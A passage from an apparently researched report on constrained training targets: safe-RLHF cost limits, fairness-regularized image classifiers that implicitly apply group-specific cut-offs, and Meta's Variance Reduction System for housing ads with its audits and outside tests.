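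The table is weaker evidence that rectification alone explains RePO's lead. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost and trained with 2.5 times the learning rate, so some of the difference may come from stronger training. The two Alpaca models are a better match because their average costs are similar, and the gap in safe answers between them is 5.5 points. But the Safe RLHF model in that pair was one Dai's team had released, with its own training settings. A cleaner test would tune both methods to the same average cost and then count the unsafe answers. The same cost model also guided the training and scored the answers, though GPT-4 favored RePO too when it judged answers to 100 of the test prompts, rating 94% of RePO's Alpaca answers safe and 81% of Safe RLHF's.

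A capped penalty discourages harmful answers without forbidding them. RePO did not lower the reward model's helpfulness scores, but it left 4% of answers unsafe on Alpaca and 9% on Llama.

### Confidence bounds, fixed penalties and whole distributions

A different weakness of Safe RLHF is that it estimates the average from a sample, so the true average may be over the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two stages. During training, they require the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay under the limit. Afterwards, they test the model on prompts they had set aside and calculate an upper confidence bound,

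$$\overline{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $m$ the number of test prompts and $t$ a constant from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

This guarantee covers only the average, so a model can still offset harmful answers with harmless ones. With 4,000 test prompts and a 10% allowed chance of error, the margin in the example is about 0.05. The 60–40 model would fail the final test, but a model with 38% of its answers at +3 and the rest at −2 has an average of −0.10 and would pass. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

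An average proven to be below the limit of zero is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe or unsafe labels. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so nothing ties a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every model passed the final test and none broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. With a larger model and one run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. The caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. The method could still have a drawback, since a developer whose model fails the final test has no new model to release.

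Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the moving multiplier and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\ 0\big)$$

with a fixed λ. This looks like RePO, but here the maximum applies to the average instead of to each cost. In the 60–40 example the penalty is zero. The paper acknowledges that it enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", on the grounds that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. Its theorem is about the average too. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a λ of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best solution within ε of the limit.

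The choice of λ determines how much helpfulness the method gives up. At λ = 30, all the answers in one test were safe, but many useful ones lost much of their helpfulness score, so the team settled on 20. Human judges then preferred the model's answers for helpfulness in 602 of 1,172 comparisons with Safe RLHF, and preferred Safe RLHF's in 503. Most of the safety gain seems to need a second change, a new cost model trained only on safe or unsafe labels. Adding the fixed penalty alone raised the share of answers that people judged safe from 64.0% to 70.3%. The new cost model alone raised it to 75.3%, and the two together raised it to 93.6%.

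Part of the high-confidence team later studied the spread of costs in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which points out that an average can miss rare, severe harms. They want the new model to be no more likely than the original to exceed any given cost. Suppose 60% of the original's answers had a cost of −1 and 40% had a cost of +2, for an average of 0.2. A new model with the costs in the earlier 60–40 example would lower the average to 0 but fail this standard, because 40% of its answers would have costs above 2, while none of the original's did.

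The quantity used in training is looser. It is the sum of the improvements when both models' harm scores are ranked from lowest to highest and compared position by position, with nothing subtracted where the new model is worse. In this example, it would include the improvement of 0.6 from the safer answers but not the deterioration in the harmful ones. Developers can give the worst positions more weight, which helps if those are the ones that improve. The formula still allows a model to score well while its harmful answers get worse, but this may matter little in practice, since the paper reports less harm than Safe RLHF at competitive helpfulness.

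### What a true average leaves out

A developer can truthfully report that the Llama model's average cost is −6.92 against a limit of 0, but that doesn't tell readers that almost a quarter of the answers are unsafe, or which requests get those answers. Seeing the trade-off requires breaking the results down by prompt, which the developer may never have done.

All of this evidence concerns an explicit target and developers' figures. These studies scored answers and did not test whether the models could describe the trade-off, so they provide no evidence about the models' own reports.

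Peng and colleagues could find the compensation, which the average didn't reveal, because Dai's team had released its prompts, its scoring models and a trained model. Breaking results down by type of request also reveals more than the average does. GPT-4 rated the released Safe RLHF model's answers safe on 81% of prompts from the team's own test set, 66% of a set of malicious instructions, 43% of requests for hateful speech and 22% of prompts about physical safety. The last three sets came from elsewhere, so unfamiliar prompts may explain part of the drop.

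The average also depends on the cost model's accuracy. Dai and colleagues reported that their final cost model sorted safe from unsafe answers correctly about 86% of the time. When Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labeled answers, it flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. These results are hard to reconcile, though a different cut-off or version of the model could explain the difference. Either way, readers need the cost model's error rates along with the average, and the share of answers with a cost above zero in each category of harm, of which Dai's team already had 14.

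## Image classifiers trained to equal acceptance rates

The harm studies scored models' answers without looking inside the models. Researchers have examined image classifiers more closely. These are networks that take a picture and return a label such as "smiling" or "not smiling". The target is demographic parity, meaning the network should give the favourable label to men and women at the same rate. Developers use each person's sex during training to compute the gap between the two rates, then release a network that receives only the picture. Several machine-learning papers assert that such a network cannot treat people differently by sex, because it is never given their sex.

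### Rebuilding a missing group label

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, disputed this with a short argument. Let $x$ be the features the model receives and $z$ the person's group. If some function $g$ recovers the group from the features, so that $z=g(x)$, then the model can reproduce any rule that uses both:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x, g(x)).$$

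A classifier can equalize acceptance rates by using a separate cut-off for each group, and training that rewards accuracy favors such a rule. Lipton and colleagues proved that, among all rules that keep the gap in acceptance rates under a given limit, the most accurate one uses group-specific cut-offs. Closing the gap loses the least accuracy when the rule changes only the closest calls, accepting people just below the line in one group and rejecting people just above it in the other.

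When the features only partly reveal group membership, the correction affects some of the wrong people. The paper simulates 2,000 job applicants. Past employers hired on work experience alone, and an applicant with about 10 years had even odds of being hired. Women averaged 5 years and men 11, and women had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then trained a classifier on experience and hair length with an existing fairness method, which used sex only during training. Hiring rates were almost equal, with the women's rate at 105% of the men's, because the classifier gave a bonus for long hair, like the school bonus in the earlier hiring example. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got before, and several long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs.

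The same thing happened with real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers added a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. On the half of the records kept for testing, the fairness method turned 43 admissions into rejections, 5 of them for women. It raised the women's admission rate from 71% of the men's to 77.6%, which was the most it could achieve. Openly using separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

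Later proofs support the argument. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, showed that when predicting a quantity such as salary for two groups, the best predictor that satisfies parity without seeing a person's group still relies on an estimate of it. They credit a 2023 paper with the proof for yes-or-no decisions. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, covered several groups and approximate parity. Their best rule moves each person's cut-off by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. These results describe ideal models, and a network trained by small steps on a finite set of pictures may behave differently.

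### Probing networks at twelve strengths of λ

A network can in principle reach equal acceptance rates in two ways. It can drop information about group from its internal state, so that nothing later in the network can depend on it, or it can separate the groups more sharply and apply a different standard to each. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested which method trained networks use.

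Their networks give each picture $x$ a score $f(x)$ and return the favourable label if the score is above zero. The regularizer is

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1}\sigma(f(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0}\sigma(f(x_i))\right)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the group of person $i$, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups, and σ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the average probability is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, $R$ is 0.04, and a λ of 5 adds 0.2 to the quantity that training minimizes. The formula contains only the two averages, so it is a quota-like target in the strict sense.

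Lohaus and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. They chose nine labels, including "male", "young", "smiling" and "attractive", and ran an experiment on each of the 72 ordered pairs, with one label as the prediction target and the other as the protected attribute. Some of these protected attributes, such as smiling, are of no legal interest and serve only to test the method. For each pair they trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, at twelve values of λ from 0 to 30. The network's score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in its last layer. The team froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from those numbers.

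They measured the trend with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe's accuracy rises with every increase in λ and −1 if it falls with every increase. The correlation was positive in 71 of the 72 experiments and statistically significant in 62. The one negative result was indistinguishable from no trend. In networks that predicted attractiveness with sex as the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

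So the ordinary network already contained enough information to tell men from women about 90% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. The regularizer strengthened this distinction. The 72 experiments share pictures and labels, so they are not independent. But the trend also appeared with a smaller network, with a second set of face photographs, and with a method called massaging, which changes the labels of borderline training examples instead of adding a regularizer. The trend was statistically significant less often with a regularizer that used the absolute gap instead of its square.

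The structure of the network suggests why this happens. The regularizer acts only on the final score, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's 2,048 numbers. If one group's scores are too low on average, the simplest correction is to add a constant for that group, but a weighted sum can do this only if some combination of those numbers separates the groups. A larger λ requires a larger correction, so applying it to the wrong person raises the loss more.

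### The two-headed network

Since a probe cannot show that a network uses the information, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that uses the group openly and checked whether it made the same decisions. It has two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer. One head, $f$, predicts the target label as usual. The other, $g$, predicts the protected attribute, and training pulls it toward 0 for one group and 1 for the other. A weighted sum of the two gives the final score:

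$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1 g(x) + a_2.$$

Suppose $a_1=2$ and $a_2=-1$, and consider a person with $f(x)=0.4$, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. If the second head places the person in group 1, the final score is $0.4+2-1=1.4$ and the person gets the favourable label. If it places the same person in group 0, the score is $0.4+0-1=-0.6$ and the person doesn't get it. People placed in group 1 therefore need an $f$ above −1, or a probability above 27%, while those placed in group 0 need an $f$ above 1, or a probability above 73%. These separate cut-offs depend on the group the network predicts, so a member of group 0 whom the second head places in group 1 gets the lower cut-off.

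Both heads are weighted sums of the same last layer $v(x)$, with $f(x)=w_f\cdot v(x)+b_f$ and $g(x)=w_g\cdot v(x)+b_g$. They therefore merge into one:

$$F(x) = (w_f+a_1w_g)\cdot v(x) + (b_f+a_1b_g+a_2).$$

After merging, the network has the same architecture as an ordinary one. Nothing in the file shows that each of the 2,048 weights is the sum of a weight for attractiveness and a weight for sex.

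Next, the team searched for values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that made the two-headed network reproduce the decisions of networks trained with the regularizer. No reconstruction can be perfect, because retraining the same network from a different random start changes roughly 7% of its decisions. For attractiveness and sex, the two-headed network matched the regularized network about as well as a retrained copy did, at every value of λ. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of $g$ from the regularized network's scores recovered the decisions of a network trained without any fairness target. The match was weaker in some other cases, such as ResNet50 networks that predicted whether a person looked young.

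Lohaus and colleagues measured how much the decisions depended on the inferred group by replacing each person's $g(x)$ with the median value of the other group. In the version that matched the fairest regularized networks, this changed about 30% of the decisions on attractiveness, and with massaging it changed up to 35%. All the changes were from unfavourable to favourable in one sex and the reverse in the other, as we would expect from separate cut-offs. For smiling, the regularizer had only narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 10. Few of those decisions changed, and the team could not distinguish the effect from the randomness of training.

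This is good but indirect evidence that the attractiveness networks apply something like separate cut-offs, because the researchers altered $g$ in the two-headed imitation, not in the regularized network itself. An imitation with only two components will also attribute to sex anything closely correlated with it, such as makeup or hair.

The reconstruction also shows which people are probably worse off because of their group. In the example above, they are the people with an $f$ between −1 and 1 whom the network places in group 0. They get the unfavourable label, but would get the favourable one if the network placed them in group 1. Lohaus and colleagues say "probably" because a retrained network might have labelled any one person differently. They can estimate the share of people affected more confidently than they can identify the individuals.

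Both kinds of network return only a score, so any report has to come from the developer. The developer of a regularized network can document λ, but readers cannot work out the cut-offs from it. The developer of a two-headed network knows both cut-offs and can publish them with the error rate of $g$. When the researchers required an 80% cut in the gap between men and women, the two-headed network achieved this on all eight labels they tried, with accuracy within one percentage point of a method that used each person's recorded sex. The regularized network achieved the cut on only one. The two-headed network also needs only one round of training, and the developer can then choose any level of parity by changing $a_1$ and $a_2$. But readers can see the adjustment only if the developer publishes the two heads separately, or at least the numbers used to combine them.

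### Different cut-offs under US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main US law against discrimination at work. A 1991 amendment forbids employers from using "different cutoff scores" on employment tests for people of different race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to Lohaus and colleagues, this holds even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. They argue that a network trained to accept groups at equal rates can break the same rule.

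The paper first notes that inferring a person's group is no defence, citing *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), a Supreme Court case in which location was used as a proxy for race. The two-headed network infers the group and changes the cut-off accordingly, which is what the statute describes. A regularized network makes nearly the same decisions. Courts can accept evidence that an employer systematically treated one group better than similar people in another, so the paper concludes that both networks are open to the same charge.

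The argument is weakest in its definition of "similar". Lohaus and colleagues count two people as similar if a classifier trained without regard to fairness gives them the same score, $f(x)$. If that classifier learned from biased past decisions, equal scores may not mean equal merit, and the employer could argue that the cut-offs only correct the error. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence in narrow circumstances. Legal scholars also disagree about fairness training in general. Kroll and colleagues had said that building non-discrimination into a system's initial design was safer for employers than adjusting scores afterwards. Bent argued that using race in training together with any fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, that the answer depends on the system and the data, and cite no court ruling on a network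 of this kind.

The paper's reply to Kroll and colleagues matters most for disclosure. It argues that the view that fairness training is legally safer than open adjustment depends on nobody understanding how the trained system makes its decisions. If that is right, an employer who examines a hiring network and writes down the cut-offs creates evidence against itself, while one who never looks has no such record to disclose. The law would then discourage the documentation that could explain the adjustment. The paper calls for reform that explicitly permits fairness methods, and notes that European Union law gives employers more room to correct indirect discrimination.

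### Limits and later tests

Lohaus and colleagues claim only that some fairness methods behave this way on some datasets. All their data are photographs of faces, in which sex is easy to see. Sex was much harder to infer from the admissions records in Lipton's study, so a network trained on such records could not apply separate cut-offs accurately. Lohaus and colleagues also tested only one target, demographic parity. They did not test methods that train a network to remove group information from its internal state, and they do not expect the result to extend to those methods, but they leave open whether such a network still uses the information in earlier layers.

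Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a range of λ since. The nearest thing to it comes from Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, who propose a method that divides the last layer into a part used for prediction and a part that collects group information. They compared it with older methods, using linear probes on three datasets. The figures below are the probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over the groups so that a large group doesn't dominate:

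| Training method | Income, by sex | Age from faces, by race | Reoffending, by sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.7 | 69.4 | 45.1 |
| Penalty on the gap between groups' scores | 73.7 | – | – |
| Penalty on dependence between predictions and group | 72.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Training against a network that guesses the group | 80.0 | 70.0 | 48.7 |
| FairSplit, prediction part only | 60.5 | 48.9 | 25.3 |
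| Random guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

The two penalties are the closest relatives of the regularizer that Lohaus and colleagues used, and the results are mixed. The gap penalty made sex slightly easier to find, by about as much as results vary between training runs. The dependence penalty made race harder to find. Shkabrii and colleagues probed each method at only one strength, so their figures cannot show whether the information grows as the target counts for more. Linear probes can also miss information. A more flexible probe on the income data found sex with 78.5% to 80.6% accuracy under every method, including FairSplit. (*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, where a linear probe's accuracy also depends on the data and the sample size.)

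FairSplit's own result on CelebA was closer to the original finding. It reduced the gap between men and women in predicted attractiveness from 52.8 percentage points to 18.3, yet a linear probe could identify sex from the prediction part of the network with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. The increase is small, but FairSplit was designed to move information about sex out of that part.

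Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge the rise with λ more directly in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*. They trained CelebA networks to recognize smiles and found that an attacker who could read the internal state recovered sex less well after fairness training. Differences in their setup could explain the opposite result. They aimed at equal error rates and similar measures instead of equal acceptance rates, and some of their methods try to remove group information. They also skewed the training data nine to one between a majority and a minority group, which may have led the ordinary networks to rely on sex more than usual and left more for fairness training to remove. The rise with λ therefore has solid support for parity training on face photographs, but it isn't a general property of fairness training.

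An outsider learns less from the decisions alone. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, trained small networks to parity on census, criminal, medical and face data, and found that this made it harder for an attacker who saw only the outputs to infer a person's race or sex. This is consistent with the probe results, because if both groups receive the favourable label equally often, the label by itself carries no information about group, even when the network used the group to assign it. Submitting matched test files is also harder here than with job applications, because a photograph has no field for sex that a tester can change. But Tian and colleagues inferred sex more successfully by comparing the fair network's outputs with those of the version trained without a fairness target.

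Checking for the adjustment also raises a privacy problem, because a probe or a second head assigns a sex or race to people who never stated one. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) points out that CelebA's "male" label records what annotators saw in a photograph. Even an accurate probe therefore reproduces their judgment and gets some people wrong. The paper recommends inferring such labels only where the operator already lawfully holds them, or inside an audit of the operator's own system that never affects a decision about a person. Under those conditions, the companies that trained the networks would do most of the probing.

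## Meta's system for matching ad audiences to demographic ratios

In January 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began running US housing ads through a network trained to meet a demographic target. The target came from a lawsuit, and its numbers are public. Meta has published much of the system's design, and outside researchers have tested it with real ads. The network doesn't write text, so this is evidence about what a developer discloses and what outsiders can find, but not about what a model reports about itself.

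### The settlement and its targets

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta's software then chooses who in that audience sees the ad. The software's choices can skew who sees the ad even if the advertiser's choices are neutral. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that the software may show women fewer ads for physics careers if they have had fewer role models in physics and show less interest in such ads.

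On June 21, 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in housing ads. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first federal suit to challenge algorithmic bias under that law. The complaint alleged, among other things, that Meta's software relied partly on sex, race and other protected characteristics to select who would see housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day, agreeing to pay a civil penalty of $115,054.

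The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a system that would bring the mix of people who see a housing ad, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. The agreement let Meta choose the method, and Meta named the system the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

The target starts from impressions, meaning single displays of an ad. Let $A$ be everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the last 30 days, and let $m_u$ be the number of ads that user $u$ saw in that time. The eligible ratio of a group $g$ is

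$$E_g=\frac{\sum_{u\in A\cap g} m_u}{\sum_{u\in A} m_u}.$$

The delivery ratio $D_g$ is the fraction of the ad's own impressions that went to the group. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

$$V=\frac12\sum_g |E_g-D_g|.$$

Variance here means the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the delivery ratios to match the eligible ratios. It is unrelated to variance in statistics. If the delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, and the eligible ratios are both 0.5, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

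The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose an audience has 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 200. The eligible ratio for men is then 0.6, and an ad that goes to equal numbers of men and women has a variance of 0.1. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the civil-rights group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects to goals that depend on earlier ad delivery. If Meta's apps have shown one group fewer ads, that group also gets a smaller share of the target.

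The agreement would have lapsed if the two sides had failed to settle on numbers. They did agree, and a joint letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed until June 27, 2026. The letter calls the share of ads that stay within a given variance "coverage". Four times out of five or better, an ad had to come within 10%, but the others could miss by any amount. The table gives the final targets and the coverage that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the settlement's outside reviewer, confirmed for May to August 2024:

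| Variance | Over 1,000 impressions: required | Over 1,000: achieved | 300 or more impressions: required | 300 or more: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| By sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| By estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Each ad has a quota-like target for the demographic mix of its impressions, and Meta has another for the share of ads that come close to their targets.

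### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever a Meta app has room for an ad, the eligible ads compete in an automatic auction. Each ad's total value is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that this user will click or take another action the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total value wins. Most advertisers only set a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bids for them.

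VRS changes the outcome by multiplying the bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score worth 5 cents, for a total of 25 cents, and a rival ad has a total of 28 cents. A multiplier of 1.2 raises the housing ad to 29 cents, and it wins. (This multiplier scales a bid and isn't the λ of earlier sections.)

A controller, trained by reinforcement learning on past data, decides when to adjust an ad's bid. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta describe the design in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For each pairing of a user with a housing ad, the controller receives an embedding, which is a list of numbers in which another model has summarized the user. It also receives the direction in which the ad is currently off target, for example that women are getting too few of its impressions.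 It then either raises the bid or leaves it alone, although Meta can also set it to lower bids. Sex and race have separate controllers, and a set of rules combines their decisions. The controllers don't keep learning while they run.

In training, the reward comes at the end of an episode:

$$R=-\sum_g \operatorname{sign}(v_g)\,\Delta_g.$$

Here $\Delta_g$ is the number of impressions that group $g$ gained during the episode, and $v_g$ is its delivery ratio minus its eligible ratio at the start. If women started below their eligible ratio, an episode that adds 60 impressions for women and 40 for men earns a reward of 60 − 40 = 20, and so does one that adds 20 for women and none for men. The system therefore gets no more reward for showing the ad more widely than for showing it less to the group that is ahead. The reward also doesn't depend on price, or on whether the 60 impressions went to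 60 women or to one.

The controller never receives a user's sex or race. Meta counts users by the sex reported in their profiles. To estimate race, it sends batches of surnames and zip codes to a program that uses census statistics, through a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and returns group totals. Meta adds random noise to these totals so that nobody can work out a single person's race from them. As an ad runs longer, the noise shrinks relative to the count with the square root of the number of batches, so the relative error after a hundred batches is a tenth of what it is after one.

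But the embedding is the controller's only information about the user. If the controller raises women's share of an ad's impressions, it must be raising bids more often for women than for men, and it can only do that by using something in the embedding that correlates with sex, as the image classifiers did with faces. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that if VRS works, its end effect is the same as using the demographic variables directly. This is right for the totals but not necessarily for individuals, since a woman whose Facebook activity resembles that of most men may get the adjustment meant for men.

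Meta has explored scrambling the embeddings with a secret rotation as a further safeguard. This would make it harder to reconstruct how the summaries were produced. It wouldn't remove information about sex, because a linear probe trained on the rotated embeddings would do as well as one trained on the originals if all users got the same rotation.

### What reaches the reviewer and the advertisers

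Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed the system every four months. Meta proposed and pays the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it. For every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a scrambled ID, the start and end dates, the counts of eligible and actual impressions by sex and estimated race, and Meta's own variance figures. It recalculated the variances and the coverage. Its results matched Meta's exactly on all eight targets, as we would expect when both apply the same formula to the same totals.

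Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it created a synthetic data set of 10 million surname and location pairs and 10,000 ads, and had Meta run its sampling and race estimation on it. Meta estimates each ad's eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users, and Guidehouse found no bias in how Meta drew these samples. Guidehouse also rechecked the real data, counting every ad with a doubtful sample or inconsistent impression counts as a failure. The largest drop in the share of ads that passed was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target.

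These checks establish that Meta's arithmetic was right and that parts of its software did what the company described, but not that the impression counts were accurate. The reviewer also received nothing about prices, the number of different people who saw an ad, or the bid multipliers. The settlement let it request more information only if necessary to verify the coverage targets, and the formula uses none of those items.

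Advertisers receive much less information. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, note that Meta doesn't give them the bid for each user, the estimated chance of a click, the quality score, the multiplier or the resulting change in cost. A landlord can learn from Meta's papers that VRS exists and roughly how it works, but not how it affected the landlord's own ad.

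Imana and colleagues object that Meta doesn't disclose how much noise it adds or how many impressions make up a batch, either publicly or to the reviewer. Guidehouse contradicts the claim about the reviewer, at least for the noise in the race estimates, by reporting that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department defines those noise settings. The public letter to the judge doesn't include them.

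### A test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's data, so they bought ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. Real housing ads must carry the declaration, so they used six non-housing ads instead: ads for a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions.

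The audiences came from North Carolina's voter file, which records race and sex. Each list held 30,000 people, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. For the race tests, the researchers took Black voters from some regions of the state and white voters from the others, so that a viewer's region revealed their race. They ran six ads three times for each of two attributes, which made 36 pairs.

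VRS met the settlement's requirements. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so VRS had little to correct.

Outsiders can't calculate the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This makes the figures somewhat circular, because ads measured against their own average are likely to look close to the target. However, a separate check gave almost the same ratio. Meta could match more of the white voters on the lists to accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 57% white.

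With VRS on, mean reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02% on average. The drop in reach largely explains the rise in cost, since spending a fixed budget on 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Imana and colleagues then looked at how VRS changed the number of people reached in each group. Without VRS, the hair-product ad went mostly to Black users and to women. In four of the ad's six comparisons, turning VRS on reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain a corresponding number. This is levelling down, and in those four comparisons it went further than the term suggests, because the group meant to catch up also lost viewers. The coverage figures contain only ratios, so they can't show these losses, just as an average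 harm score can't show which answers are unsafe.

Six comparisons of a single ad are too few to say how common the effect is. The experiment has other weaknesses. To keep the two copies of an ad from bidding against each other, the researchers showed them to different people, so the copies may have faced different competition. A day and $20 may also put VRS at a disadvantage, since it took a few hours to have an effect, and Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) concedes that ads with few impressions give the system fewer chances to correct itself. The ads ran in one state and the analysis covered two racial groups. (A later correction to the figures for men left the conclusions unchanged.)

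Declaring an ad as a housing ad may also do more than turn on VRS. Meta's white paper describes an effort to remove features linked to protected characteristics from all the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. If removing them makes the models predict clicks less accurately, that could account for some of the extra cost.

Another test by Imana and colleagues helps to separate the effect of VRS on the skew from that of removing features, though it doesn't separate their effects on cost. They declared the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. In October, Austin (2023) had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta was voluntarily extending VRS to both categories in the United States, so these ads should have had the same features removed as the housing ads. Yet 55% to 60% of their impressions went to Black users, compared with 43% to 44% for the copies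 declared as housing ads and 60% to 65% for those with no declaration. Removing features evidently had little effect on the skew, so VRS probably accounts for most of the change in housing ads. VRS also seems to have been set much more loosely where no court order applied. Meta hasn't published targets for job or credit ads, so it hasn't violated any, but an employer who read the announcement could easily have expected the same result as for housing.

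### What the terms leave open

The targets are based on impressions, although the lawsuit was about access to housing. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, so the delivery ratios are both 0.5. If the eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero, even though a hundred times as many men saw the ad. They recommend calculating the variance from reach, the number of different people who saw the ad. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so this would need no new kind of measurement.

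Another gap is that coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,001 impressions or a million. The terms don't say which ads may fall short, so Meta could meet the target for race by correcting the smallest 81% of housing ads and leaving the largest 19% alone.

To estimate how many impressions that would exempt, Imana and colleagues used a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, most of them from a small number of big campaigns. The largest 19% of ads accounted for about 1.03 billion impressions, or 78.9%, whereas a random 19% would have accounted for about 250 million. With the stricter limit of 5%, which 39% of ads may miss, exempting the largest ads would exclude 90.3% of all impressions from the correction.

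This calculation shows what the terms permit and is not evidence that Meta did it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that VRS operates on all housing ads on Meta's platforms, and housing ads may be less concentrated in big campaigns than political ads are. The question should be easy to settle, because Guidehouse received the number of impressions and the variance for every ad. It could have published the coverage weighted by impressions, or the variance of the largest tenth of ads, without asking Meta for more data.

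Meta defends the general approach on grounds of relevance and privacy. Timmaraju and colleagues argue that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because Meta's ranking software doesn't affect it and Meta restricts how housing advertisers can choose it. They add that ads remain reasonably relevant because the advertiser still picks the audience. Although the ranking software doesn't affect who belongs to the audience, it partly affects the eligible ratio, which weights people by how many ads Meta's software has shown them. Meta also acknowledges that the system corrects late, because measurements take time to arrive, and that it may be unable to meet its goals for sex, age and race at the same time.

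### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a method that an advertiser could carry out by hand. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. They used the same six ads and again made 36 comparisons.

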